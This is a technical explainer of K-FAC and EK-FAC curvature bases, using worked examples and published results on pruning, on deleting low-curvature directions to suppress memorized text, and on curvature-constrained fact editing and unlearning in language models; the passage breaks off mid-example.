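A linear layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W to produce s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only by adding Wᵢⱼaⱼ to sᵢ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore g aᵀ, which has rank one.

Changing the weights by ΔW changes the loss on one example by about gᵀΔW a. The Fisher matrix averages the square of this number, with labels drawn from the model, so the estimated cost of the change is ½E[(gᵀΔW a)²], where E means the average. Expanding the square gives averages of four-way products, one for every pair of weights. K-FAC splits each of them in two:

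E[gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ] ≈ E[gᵢgₖ] E[aⱼaₗ]

This step assumes that products of gradients are statistically independent of products of activations. Two small matrices, G = E[ggᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ], then contain everything needed. (In this section G is the matrix of output gradients, not the Gauss-Newton matrix.) The layer's block of the Fisher matrix becomes the *Kronecker product* G ⊗ A, which one forms by replacing each entry of G with that entry times a full copy of A. The cost of a change becomes

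½ tr(G ΔW A ΔWᵀ)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries.

Martens and Grosse write A ⊗ G instead, because they turn a matrix into a vector by stacking its columns rather than its rows. According to *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, papers usually stack columns and code usually stacks rows. For a square layer, mixing the two conventions gives wrong numbers without an error message.

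Storing G and A takes far less memory than storing the full Fisher block. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 16.8 million weights, so its full Fisher block has 281 trillion entries and would take about 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each. G and A together have 33.6 million entries and take 134 megabytes.

*The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (Du and Su, 2026) derives the same formula by replacing each example's curvature with respect to the layer's output with one matrix shared by all examples. K-FAC is therefore exact when this curvature is the same for every input. This condition holds in a network of linear layers with squared error, because the later layers apply the same linear map to every input. It generally fails in networks with ReLU units or attention, where the input affects how much each of the layer's outputs changes the loss.

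Martens and Grosse call the independence assumption "a major approximation" and doubt that it would be exact under any realistic conditions. They prove that the error depends only on third-order and higher statistical interactions, which vanish if activations and gradients are jointly Gaussian. The proof requires labels sampled from the model, so it does not cover the empirical Fisher. In a small digit classifier, the errors over all pairs of weights in the middle layers added up to 2,894, and the theoretical upper bound was 4,135. The bound is therefore fairly tight, but these totals don't measure the error's size relative to the Fisher matrix.

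### The eigenvectors and how to compute them

Let G have unit eigenvectors u_i with eigenvalues λ_i, and let A have unit eigenvectors v_j with eigenvalues μ_j. Each rank-one matrix u_i v_jᵀ is an eigenvector of G ⊗ A, with curvature λ_iμ_j. Substituting ΔW = t u_i v_jᵀ into the trace formula gives ½t²λ_iμ_j, which confirms the curvature.

Adding u_i v_jᵀ to W adds the input's component along v_j to the output's component along u_i. The eigenvalue μ_j is the average squared size of the input along v_j, and λ_i is the average squared slope of the loss as the output changes along u_i. The direction u_i v_jᵀ therefore has high curvature if inputs are often large along v_j and the model's predictions depend strongly on the output along u_i.

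```
A = 0;  G = 0;  N = 0
for each batch of text:
    run the model and keep the layer's input a at every position
    draw a label at every position from the model's predictions
    backpropagate the loss on those labels and keep g at every position
    add every a aᵀ to A and every g gᵀ to G
    add the number of positions to N
A = A / N;  G = G / N
U_G, λ = eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G
U_A, μ = eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A
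C = U_Gᵀ W U_A                    (so C[i,j] = u_iᵀ W v_j)
curvature[i,j] = λ[i] μ[j]
```

The matrix C is W in new coordinates, and U_G C U_Aᵀ equals W exactly. One ablates a direction by setting its entry in C to zero and rotating back.

Sampling the labels adds one backward pass per batch, and Martens and Grosse found that one extra pass was enough for a good estimate. Merullo and colleagues collected A and G from about 20 million tokens, in sequences of 512, for the weight matrices in a language model's MLP blocks (the layers between attention layers). They then sorted the eigenvector pairs by λ_iμ_j in descending order and kept pairs until these products added up to a chosen share of the total curvature, (Σλ_i)(Σμ_j).

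The editing method of Ikram and colleagues rotates each weight update, rather than the weights, into the K-FAC eigenbasis, sets the high-curvature entries to zero and rotates the result back. This avoids building a projection matrix, which would be as large as the full Fisher block. With the curvature matrices already computed, 3,000 edits took six minutes on one GPU.

### When activations and gradients go together

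Suppose 60% of a layer's inputs have a = g = e₁ and the other 40% have a = g = e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. (The sign of g can vary without affecting anything below.) Then A and G are both diagonal, with diagonal entries 0.6 and 0.4, and K-FAC multiplies each diagonal entry of A by each diagonal entry of G.

| Weight direction | True curvature | K-FAC | K-FAC with corrected eigenvalues |
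|---|---|---|---|
| e₁e₁ᵀ | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| e₁e₂ᵀ | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| e₂e₁ᵀ | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| e₂e₂ᵀ | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

K-FAC gets the total curvature right but ranks the directions incorrectly. It places two directions that don't affect the loss on any input above one that affects it on 40% of inputs. For example, e₁e₂ᵀ reads e₂ and writes to e₁, but the loss is never sensitive to e₁ when the input is e₂. K-FAC misses this because neither A nor G contains information about which activations occurred with which gradients.

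The problem grows with the number of things a layer does. If a layer receives 100 equally common kinds of input, each paired with its own output direction, then 100 weight directions have a true curvature of 0.01 and the other 9,900 have none, but K-FAC gives all 10,000 a curvature of 0.0001. Interpretability researchers would like to take apart this kind of layer, which handles different inputs in different ways.

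George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, introduced a correction called *EK-FAC*. It keeps the eigenvectors from K-FAC but measures the curvature along each one directly:

s_ij = E[(u_iᵀg)² (v_jᵀa)²]

This average pairs each activation with its own gradient, so it gives the correct values in the table. Computing it requires another pass over the data after the eigenvectors are known, and storing it takes one more number per weight, or 67 megabytes for the 4,096 × 4,096 layer.

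George and colleagues prove that no other set of values for these directions comes closer to the Fisher matrix in total squared error. Rotating a matrix does not change the sum of its squared entries, so they compare the matrices in the K-FAC eigenbasis. In that basis, both K-FAC and EK-FAC set all the off-diagonal entries to zero, but EK-FAC matches every diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix exactly and K-FAC generally does not. EK-FAC's total squared error is therefore never larger than K-FAC's.

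EK-FAC also has an advantage during training that doesn't apply to a finished network. Eigenvectors take a long time to compute, so optimizers update them rarely, and *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) presents EK-FAC mainly as a way to keep the curvature values current between those updates. In one layer of a digit-compressing network, George and colleagues found that EK-FAC's eigenvalues stayed much closer to those of the exact empirical Fisher than K-FAC's did. But they computed the eigenvectors once, at the start, and re-estimated only EK-FAC's eigenvalues afterwards, so much of K-FAC's error was probably due to outdated eigenvalues rather than the independence assumption.

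Correcting the curvatures does not help if the directions are wrong. If the two kinds of input in the example are equally common, A and G are both ½ times the identity matrix, so any two perpendicular vectors can serve as the eigenvectors. If the algorithm returns e₁ and e₂, the corrected curvatures are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. If it returns (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, all four are 0.25, the same as in ordinary K-FAC. In this second basis, the rest of the information is in the off-diagonal entries, which EK-FAC discards.

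### Ranking by curvature or by deletion cost

As with single weights, ranking directions by curvature and ranking them by how much deleting them would increase the loss can give opposite orders. Removing u_i v_jᵀ from W moves the weights a distance |C_ij|, so the predicted increase in loss is ½λ_iμ_jC_ij², the optimal brain damage score in rotated coordinates.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
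| Curvature λ_iμ_j | 4 | 0.01 |
| Coefficient C_ij | 0.1 | 3 |
| Predicted deletion cost | 0.02 | 0.045 |

Deleting the lowest-curvature directions first would remove direction 2 before direction 1, even though removing direction 2 is predicted to increase the loss more than twice as much. Merullo and colleagues rank directions by curvature, so a low position in their ordering does not by itself mean that W makes little use of a direction.

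The predicted loss increase from deleting a direction is a better guide than curvature to what a layer does with its current weights. As with single weights, it also depends less on how the network's weights are scaled. Curvature is the right ranking for questions about changing a model. Ikram and colleagues need to know which updates would disturb existing abilities, and an update can do so along a direction where W has a coefficient of zero. If G ⊗ A were the exact curvature, the predicted loss increases for separate directions in this basis would add up, because the quadratic formula has no cross terms between eigenvectors. They would still be predictions from second derivatives, which can be inaccurate for changes as large as removing a large coefficient.

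### EigenDamage

In *EigenDamage*, Wang, Grosse and colleagues (2019) used this score to prune image classifiers. They wanted to avoid the interactions between weights that make single-weight scores unreliable when one deletes several weights at once. George and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each found, in small digit networks, that interactions are much weaker between directions in the K-FAC eigenbasis than between individual weights.

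EigenDamage splits a layer into three steps: rotate the input into the eigenbasis, multiply by the coefficients, and rotate back. It adds up λ_iμ_jC_ij² over each row and each column of the coefficient matrix and deletes the rows and columns with the lowest totals. Deleting a whole row or column removes an eigenvector along with all its pairings, which, unlike zeroing scattered entries, makes the matrices smaller and the network faster.

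The table compares EigenDamage with the most accurate of the other methods tested, which remove whole channels (groups of weights that produce one feature map). Brackets show the share of weights removed.

| Network and images | Intact accuracy | Best other method | EigenDamage |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 92.9% (97.5%) | 92.3% (97.2%) |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 60.7% (97.6%) | 65.2% (97.3%) |
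| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 78.2% | 63.6% (93.6%) | 65.7% (95.2%) |
| PreResNet29, CIFAR-100 | 75.7% | 49.5% (93.7%) | 65.1% (92.3%) |
| VGG19, Tiny-ImageNet | 61.6% | 53.8% (67.2%) | 58.2% (61.9%) |

EigenDamage's accuracy gain over the best other method was larger on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, than on CIFAR-10 for all three networks tested on both. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse than the best other method with VGG19, slightly better with ResNet32 (93.1% against 92.8%) and much better with PreResNet29 (89.1% against 82.7%). The methods did not remove exactly the same share of weights, and with PreResNet29 on CIFAR-10, EigenDamage removed fewer (93.5% against 98.2%). Wang and colleagues retrained every network after pruning, so these accuracies partly measure how well a damaged network recovers. The training loss before retraining is better evidence about the basis. On CIFAR-10, EigenDamage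 removed 80% of VGG19's weights with almost no increase in loss, while the other methods left networks about as bad as uniform guessing.

Wang and colleagues warn that the quadratic approximation becomes inaccurate when many weights are pruned at once. They therefore prune a little, retrain, compute a new eigenbasis and repeat. This works for compression, but it can't be used to explain the original network because retraining changes it.

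### What the basis can represent

The directions u_i v_jᵀ are orthogonal, and there are as many of them as W has entries, but neither has to be true of a network's mechanisms. Suppose half of a layer's inputs point along e₁ and half point 45° away from it. The top eigenvector of A then lies at 22.5°, and the other eigenvector is perpendicular to it. Neither eigenvector points along an input the layer receives, so a mechanism that responds to only one kind of input is split across both.

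The 50–50 example had exactly tied eigenvalues, but near-ties in a real layer are almost as bad, as they are for Hessian eigenvectors. A tie between eigenvalues of A alone is enough to make the choice of v_j arbitrary for every u_i paired with it.

K-FAC as used here also ignores interactions between layers. Martens and Grosse justify this for training, where the optimizer uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix. In their digit classifier, the inverse was concentrated in the blocks for single layers, but the Fisher matrix itself was not. Their justification therefore doesn't apply to estimating how a weight change affects the loss, which uses the Fisher matrix itself. The missing blocks affect this estimate only when several layers change at once.

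Treating layers separately is sometimes convenient. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses EK-FAC to estimate how strongly each example text contributes to a concept in a language model. Because each weight matrix has its own block, the estimate splits into one score per layer, so the method can emphasize different examples at different depths.

Token positions raise a similar problem. A language model applies W at every position, and one prediction can depend on the layer's output at many earlier positions, whose effects may reinforce one another or cancel. The procedure above misses these interactions because it treats each position as a separate example. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* lists two variants for layers that reuse their weights. "Expand" keeps the positions separate, while "reduce" combines them before forming the matrices,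 which loses the differences between positions.

### Singular vectors and principal components

The usual alternatives are the singular vectors of W, which need no data, and the principal components of the layer's inputs, which need no gradients.

| Basis | Data needed | Directions in a 4,096 × 4,096 layer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors of W | None | 4,096 rank-one pieces | How large the inputs are, and which outputs matter |
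| Principal components of the inputs | Forward passes | 4,096 input directions | Which outputs matter |
| K-FAC eigenbasis | Forward and backward passes | 16.8 million rank-one directions | Which activations and gradients occur together |
| EK-FAC | The same, plus a second pass | The same 16.8 million | Interactions between the directions |

Singular vectors describe W in far fewer pieces, but ranking them by singular value accounts only for their size. Suppose W = diag(1, 10), the average squared input is 1 along the first axis and 0.0001 along the second, and the loss is equally sensitive to both outputs (G is the identity). The second axis has the larger singular value, but removing its piece is predicted to raise the loss by 0.005, compared with 0.5 for the first.

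Principal components would give the right answer in this example, because the eigenvectors of A are the principal components of the inputs, computed without subtracting the mean. If the inputs have a large mean, the first eigenvector may therefore point mostly along it. But principal components cannot identify an output that the rest of the network ignores. Ikram and colleagues prove that any weight change that leaves the layer's output the same on every input also has zero Gauss-Newton curvature, but the reverse is not true. Suppose 100 eigenvalues of A and 1,000 eigenvalues of G are zero in the 4,096 × 4,096 layer. Using only the activations, we would find 409,600 flat directions, while with K-FAC we would find about 4.4 million.

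If A and G were both multiples of the identity, the singular vectors of W would form a valid K-FAC eigenbasis, as would any other orthonormal bases. Du and Su found that the inputs to real layers are much larger along some directions than others, so A is far from a multiple of the identity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular vectors of a trained W may still line up with the main input directions, because training could make a layer most sensitive to the inputs it receives most. They did not test this alignment directly.

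## What the Kronecker-factored directions do in trained models

K-FAC estimates the curvature of weight directions without identifying what those directions do. In October 2025, Merullo and colleagues deleted the low-curvature directions from several trained models and tested which abilities suffered. Two methods from 2026 use the same kind of directions as spare capacity for new facts and skills, which seems hard to reconcile with the damage from deleting them.

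### Which directions memorized text activates

Merullo and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo-2, a family of language models whose training text is public, which let them search it for passages the models had memorized. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens of it, continued with exactly the next 48. For the 7-billion-weight model they collected 1,000 such passages, half for tuning and half for testing. They also collected 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model could supply exactly, and used these only for testing.

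They also trained a vision transformer, an image classifier with 86 million weights, on photographs, 10% of which had random labels. No rule predicts a random label, so the network could fit those images only by memorizing them.

Before deleting anything, they compared how strongly memorized and ordinary inputs activate each direction. They defined this strength as the length of Cx, where C is the direction and x is the layer input. In practice, they used only the input half of each direction, which is an eigenvector of the activation matrix A. They used the gradients only to rank the directions by curvature.

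At layer 22 of the 7-billion-weight model, memorized text activated the bottom half of the ranking 23% more strongly than ordinary text. Ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text, and in the bands between, the relative activation from memorized text increased down the ranking. In the last layer of the vision transformer, ordinary images activated the top tenth more than twice as strongly as memorized ones. Singular vectors of the weight matrices separated the two kinds of text in a few layers but did not show this ordering. The separation in the vision transformer grew with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, so it depends partly on how a network is trained.

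*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an article by the researchers' employer, Goodfire, suggests that memorized examples "live in a common region of the curvature spectrum". The language-model ratios are too modest to imply that memorized examples are stored separately. Both memorized and ordinary text activate the top and bottom halves of the spectrum.

### Deleting the low-curvature directions

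Merullo and colleagues edited the two matrices that feed the hidden neurons of each MLP block in layers 23 to 25 of the 7-billion-weight model. They kept the highest-curvature directions, which together held 60% of each matrix's total curvature, and deleted the rest.

They compared this edit with two alternatives. One truncates a matrix's singular value decomposition, dropping the smallest components without using any data. The other, BalancedSubnet, learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model fails on a list of memorized passages but still predicts other text well.

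| Model and edit | Exact recitation, training text | Exact recitation, quotations | Near-exact recitation, quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.0 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.8 |
| 7B, singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.5 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 23.2 |
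| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 39.9% | 26.5 |
| 1B, singular values | 3.2% | 39.6% | 48.5% | 26.9 |

The quotations are the better test because nobody used them to tune any of the edits. BalancedSubnet does poorly on them, presumably because it learned to suppress the kind of passage on its list. It also tends to break the model's output, and on many memorized prompts the edited model repeats "measure". After the K-FAC edit, the model writes more fluently. Given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, it places Privet Drive in London, but it can still recite the start of the US Constitution.

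The edit suppresses recitation but does not erase all of the memorized information. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the positions of the prompts, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that some would return with further training.

In the vision transformer, the K-FAC edit changed the first and last MLP blocks and kept 75% of the curvature. The share of mislabelled images that the network gave their random labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%. The share it labelled correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Truncating singular values removed just as much memorization but restored fewer correct labels (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%. The same kind of network trained without random labels reached 77.2% on new images, so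 the K-FAC edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad labels.

### From logic to arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues then gave the edited 7-billion-weight model a range of standard tests, including "open-book" questions, which come with a text that contains the answer, and "closed-book" questions, which the model has to answer from memory.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
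|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

These ranges cover only a selection of tests, and the full results vary more. On multistep arithmetic, the model's accuracy fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, so it kept only 40% of its original score. The best logic result, on true-or-false expressions, was 12 more correct answers out of 250. Percentages of the original score can also mislead when guessing yields a high score. On a two-choice test of formal fallacies, the model kept 96% of its accuracy, going from 54% to 52%, but its original score was barely better than chance.

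Exact recitation is also an unusually strict test. If a model got each token right 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would recite only 3% of 48-token passages without a mistake. Part of the gap between recitation and everything else therefore comes from how recitation is scored.

Pairs of tests in the same format avoid this problem and support the pattern. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model's accuracy from memory fell from 78.0% to 64.8%, but its accuracy when given the relevant article fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at 26% in computer science.

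The errors in mathematics seem to come from calculation. In one word problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the edited model followed the same reasoning as the original and correctly wrote 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. BalancedSubnet lowered accuracy only to 61.0% despite slightly higher perplexity, so worse general prediction does not necessarily cause this loss of arithmetic.

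Accuracy appears to fall more on rarer facts. Across 26 kinds of fact, such as the largest city of a country or the lead singer of a band, accuracy on the most common kinds changed by only a few points. For the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest kinds, it fell by 78% of its original value. However, Merullo and colleagues ranked the kinds by how consistently an earlier model, OLMo-1, encodes each one in a simple linear form, a measure only roughly related to frequency. Guessing may also help with common facts, since a country's most famous city is often its largest.

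### How much of this curvature explains

Truncating singular values, which requires neither data nor gradients, worked almost as well as K-FAC on the 7-billion-weight model. The two edits' results differed by two training passages out of 500 and about seven quotations out of 512, and truncation gave the lower perplexity. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on near-exact quotations, on the smaller language model and on the vision transformer. The two edits are not directly comparable, because the best singular-value edit mainly changed one matrix in layer 21, while the K-FAC edit covered three later layers.

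Merullo and colleagues report task scores only for K-FAC and BalancedSubnet, so they don't show whether truncating singular values damages arithmetic just as much. If it does, removing a large part of a late layer may damage arithmetic almost regardless of how that part is chosen. Deleting random K-FAC directions until perplexity reached 22.8 would be a good control, but they report no such test.

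The K-FAC statistics need no labels, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds. Goodfire acknowledges this and hopes that later versions could make the choice from general statistics alone. The quotations played no part in the choice, so the results on them are still fair. However, these results show only that low-curvature directions in the three selected layers matter for recitation, and the same may not be true of every layer.

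Each deleted direction has fairly low curvature, but together they may hold up to 40% of the total. Deleting them raised perplexity on ordinary text by a fifth, an increase in loss of 0.18 per token, so the model had been using them for more than memorized passages.

Memorized text depends on directions of low average curvature. Goodfire explains this by noting that changing the weights along such a direction affects the loss on very few examples. This is a better explanation than the one from Merullo and colleagues, who write that sharp directions specific to single examples "largely cancel" in the average. They can't cancel in the Fisher matrix, because no example can contribute negative curvature, so averaging can only dilute the curvature of a rarely used direction.

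Dilution fits the results for recitation and rare facts, but it is less clear whether it explains those for arithmetic. The model may look up sums much as it looks up facts, or it may use a precise general method that many small deletions disrupt. Merullo and colleagues note that low-curvature directions could contain sophisticated mechanisms of this kind. Their activation test cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it shows only that arithmetic problems activate the low-curvature directions relatively strongly.

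### Writing new facts into flat directions

CrispEdit, an editing method that Ikram and colleagues published in February 2026, puts new facts into weight directions along which the loss on ordinary text is nearly flat, to preserve the model's other abilities.

They first tested K-FAC on the small digit classifier that they retrained on pictures of clothing. Blocking changes along the leading directions of K-FAC or EK-FAC worked reasonably close to as well as using the exact Gauss-Newton matrix, while using the activation matrix alone gave a clearly worse trade-off between the old task and the new one. This is evidence that K-FAC's approximations do little harm when the aim is to avoid damaging what the network has already learned. However, in this test they recalculated the blocked directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, while the main version for language models computes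 them once, before editing.

The main tests used curvature measured on Wikipedia text in five layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The model was then trained on 3,000 new facts, and another language model judged whether the edited model's answers were correct. The table shows results for ZsRE, one of three collections of facts. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Method | New facts answered correctly | GSM8K | IFEval | Time |
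|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1% | 73.5% | 69.3% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5 minutes |
| Adam-NSCL, which protects activations only | 16.6% | 39.5% | 29.6% | 29 minutes |
| AlphaEdit, which also protects activations only | 70.1% | 45.5% | 47.7% | 7.3 hours |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 76.0% | 67.9% | 4 minutes |

Each ability test used only 200 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little, but CrispEdit's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is large. The abilities it preserves include producing normal text. When asked what kind of voice the singer Marina Rebeka has, the fine-tuned model began the answer and then repeated its last syllables indefinitely.

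Recall of the new facts depends on the prompt. On the WikiBigEdit collection, CrispEdit got 77.0% of the facts right when a fixed introduction asked for an answer, but only 28.4% with the bare question. AlphaEdit scored about 73% both ways. CrispEdit also protected abilities less well on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B. After the ZsRE edits, the model's IFEval score fell from 48.3% to 32.8%, though its GSM8K score didn't fall.

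The results also depend on how much of the curvature is protected. When Ikram and colleagues protected 99% of it, the model learned only 37.8% of the ZsRE facts, because too few directions remained. Protecting 50% was harmless on ZsRE, but on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, it lowered the GSM8K score from 73.5% to 43.5% and the IFEval score from 69.3% to 50.4%. They protected 70% for ZsRE and 90% for the other two datasets.

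### Learning and unlearning in flat directions

*CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) extended the idea to learning whole skills and removing unwanted knowledge. CrispEdit ranks pairs of eigenvectors by the product of their eigenvalues, whereas CurvDelta discards the leading eigenvectors of each K-FAC matrix and uses only pairs of the remaining ones. This excludes some flat directions, such as those that pair a large eigenvalue with a tiny one, but it gives the allowed change the simple form P_out δ P_in, where δ is any matrix and the two P's remove the leading eigenvectors. CurvLoRA applies the same formula to LoRA, a common method that trains a low-rank change instead of a full matrix.

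CurvDelta also fixes a weakness in CrispEdit. CrispEdit removes the high-curvature part of each gradient and passes the rest to the Adam optimizer, which rescales every weight separately. If the only allowed direction is (1, 0.1), Adam's first step will be proportional to (1, 1), which lies partly outside that direction. CurvDelta applies the restriction to the weight change itself, so the optimizer cannot undo it.

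Xiao and colleagues trained two language models on mathematics and measured curvature on 256 samples of web text. "Knowledge" in the table is the average score on TriviaQA, another set of closed-book questions, and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Replay mixes ordinary text into the training data and does not use curvature.

| Training method | Gemma-3-1B, GSM8K | Gemma-3-1B, knowledge | Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | Llama-2-7B, knowledge |
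|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9% | 18.1% | 59.3% | 31.7% |
| Replay | 36.8% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 42.5% |
| CrispEdit | 32.8% | 23.4% | 60.1% | 36.9% |
| CurvDelta | 36.9% | 22.9% | 58.4% | 41.8% |
| CurvLoRA | 33.7% | 21.3% | 56.6% | 44.7% |

CurvDelta learned about as much mathematics as ordinary fine-tuning and lost much less knowledge. Replay did slightly better than CurvDelta on both measures with Llama but much worse on knowledge with Gemma. On a similar test with programming, CurvDelta had the best balance between learning and keeping knowledge for both models.

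These results fit the finding that arithmetic depends on low-curvature directions, since a model can evidently learn mathematics by changing its weights only along directions that are flat on web text. They do not show whether existing arithmetic ability survives such changes, because both models scored zero on GSM8K before training.

The unlearning tests are closer to the work on memorization. Xiao and colleagues measured curvature on the material the model should keep, then trained it to forget other material. One benchmark uses a language model that can recite books. With one training objective, CurvDelta reduced the model's score for word-for-word recall from 99.7 to 0.5, while its score for knowledge of the same books fell only from 46.6 to 39.7. Knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 69.1 to 65.5. A model can therefore lose far more of its ability to recite a text than of its knowledge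 of that text, as also happened when Merullo and colleagues deleted directions. With a different objective, retained knowledge fell further, to 55.8, so the low-curvature restriction alone doesn't fully protect what the model should keep.

On a benchmark about fictional authors, Xiao and colleagues also repeated the training in sets of high-curvature and random directions as large as the low-curvature set. At the largest learning rate, both versions lost general ability but still forgot less than the low-curvature version. Choosing directions by curvature therefore helps more than limiting their number alone.

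Curvature was much worse at predicting the size of the side effects. For CurvLoRA, Xiao and colleagues compared the quadratic K-FAC estimate with the measured KL divergence between the old and new predictions on text the model should retain. Across nine settings, the measured values ranged from 0.013 to 0.074, while the estimates ranged from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 9 × 10⁻⁸. They also derived an upper bound on the divergence, assuming that the quadratic K-FAC model holds, but the measured values were at least 2,400 times that bound.

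Part of the gap between the estimated and measured divergence may come from how the gradients are scaled. If software averages the loss over 2,000 tokens before computing gradients, each gradient is 2,000 times too small and the gradient matrix is 4 million times too small. But a constant factor cannot explain the whole gap, because the measured divergence was 800,000 times the estimate in one setting and 25 million times in another. The estimates did follow the right trends, rising with the learning rate and falling as the method protected more curvature, so they are useful for comparing settings but not as a guarantee.

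The same experiments also tested CrispEdit independently, with mixed results. In the mathematics test, it preserved Gemma's knowledge better than CurvDelta did. In an unlearning test with the fictional authors, its predictions on retained text drifted further (a KL divergence of 0.75) than those of ordinary fine-tuning (0.62) or CurvDelta (0.15). Xiao and colleagues attribute some of CrispEdit's difficulty to Adam. But when they projected the gradients as CrispEdit does, using CurvDelta's directions, general ability fell by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so Adam may not account for most of the drift.

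### Flat directions that are already in use

Model-editing methods assume that low-curvature directions can be changed with little effect on the model, yet deleting such directions damages arithmetic and recall of rare facts. These findings conflict partly because the methods include different directions. Merullo and colleagues kept the directions with 60% of the curvature and deleted the rest, which held the other 40%.

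| Method | Data for measuring curvature | Curvature the remaining directions can hold | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC deletion | 20 million tokens of training text | Up to 40% of the total | Set to zero |
| CrispEdit | Wikipedia text | Up to 10–30% | Small changes added |
| CurvDelta at its 90% setting | Web text, or text to retain | Up to 1% | Small changes added |

CurvDelta's figure is so low because the remaining eigenvectors of each K-FAC matrix hold at most 10% of that matrix's total, and 10% of 10% is 1%. CurvDelta would therefore protect many of the directions that the deletion experiment removed, and CrispEdit would protect some of them. The models, layers and matrices also differ, so nobody has yet compared deletion and editing on the same directions.

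The size of the change also matters. If a direction has a coefficient of 1 in the weight matrix, deleting it moves the weights by 1, while an edit might move them by only 0.05. In the quadratic approximation, the deletion raises the loss 400 times as much. The edit leaves the direction's response to an input at 95% or 105% of its usual size, while the deletion removes the response entirely. A small edit can therefore be made along a direction that stores a rare fact without erasing the fact.

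This may explain why most of CrispEdit's edits preserved GSM8K performance even though the curvature was estimated from Wikipedia, which contains little arithmetic. The drop on CounterFact when only 50% of the curvature was protected looks like more general damage, since instruction-following fell too.

Many small changes in flat directions can evidently add up to an effect that isn't small. CurvDelta's KL divergence of 0.15 per token in the unlearning test is close to the 0.18 rise in loss from deleting directions in OLMo-2, though the models, texts and measures differ.

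The average curvature also does little to protect knowledge that is rare in the sample. Ikram and colleagues tested whether the CounterFact edits disturbed facts about similar subjects. The model's score on these facts fell from 89.4% to 55.2%, hardly better than the 47.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and below the 69.1% after AlphaEdit. The edits may have overwritten these facts, or the model may have learned to apply its new answers too widely. Either way, a model can keep its scores on broad tests and still lose much of this narrower knowledge.

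Llama's closed-book knowledge held up better in the mathematics test. It kept 91% of its TriviaQA accuracy with CurvDelta and 98% with CurvLoRA. Merullo and colleagues roughly sorted their factual questions by how common the facts are, but neither editing study did. Doing so on an edited model would be the most direct test of whether adding new facts makes the model lose rare ones.

When edits arrive in batches, Ikram and colleagues measure curvature on the new facts after each batch and add it to the running K-FAC matrices, so that later batches avoid the previously flat directions those facts now use. With batches of 100, the model answered 71.1% of all the ZsRE facts correctly after the last batch, compared with 80.5% when it learned them all together. The same step could protect rare facts that a model already knows, if the sample includes them and averaging doesn't make their contribution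 to the curvature too small.

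## Splitting curvature by example

K-FAC averages curvature over a dataset, so directions that few inputs use contribute little to the result. Its eigenvectors are also always orthogonal, though a network's mechanisms need not be. One way to avoid both problems is to compute a separate curvature matrix for each input and look for weight directions that these matrices share.

### Two inputs with overlapping directions

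Suppose a network has two weights. Its output on input A responds only to the part of a weight change along h₁ = (1, 0), and its output on input B only to the part along h₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which is 53° away. The two curvature matrices are

F_A = h₁h₁ᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

F_B = h₂h₂ᵀ = [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

If the inputs are equally common, the average is [[0.68, 0.24], [0.24, 0.32]], with eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2.

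| Direction of movement | Curvature on A | Curvature on B |
|---|---|---|
| First eigenvector of the average, (0.89, 0.45) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
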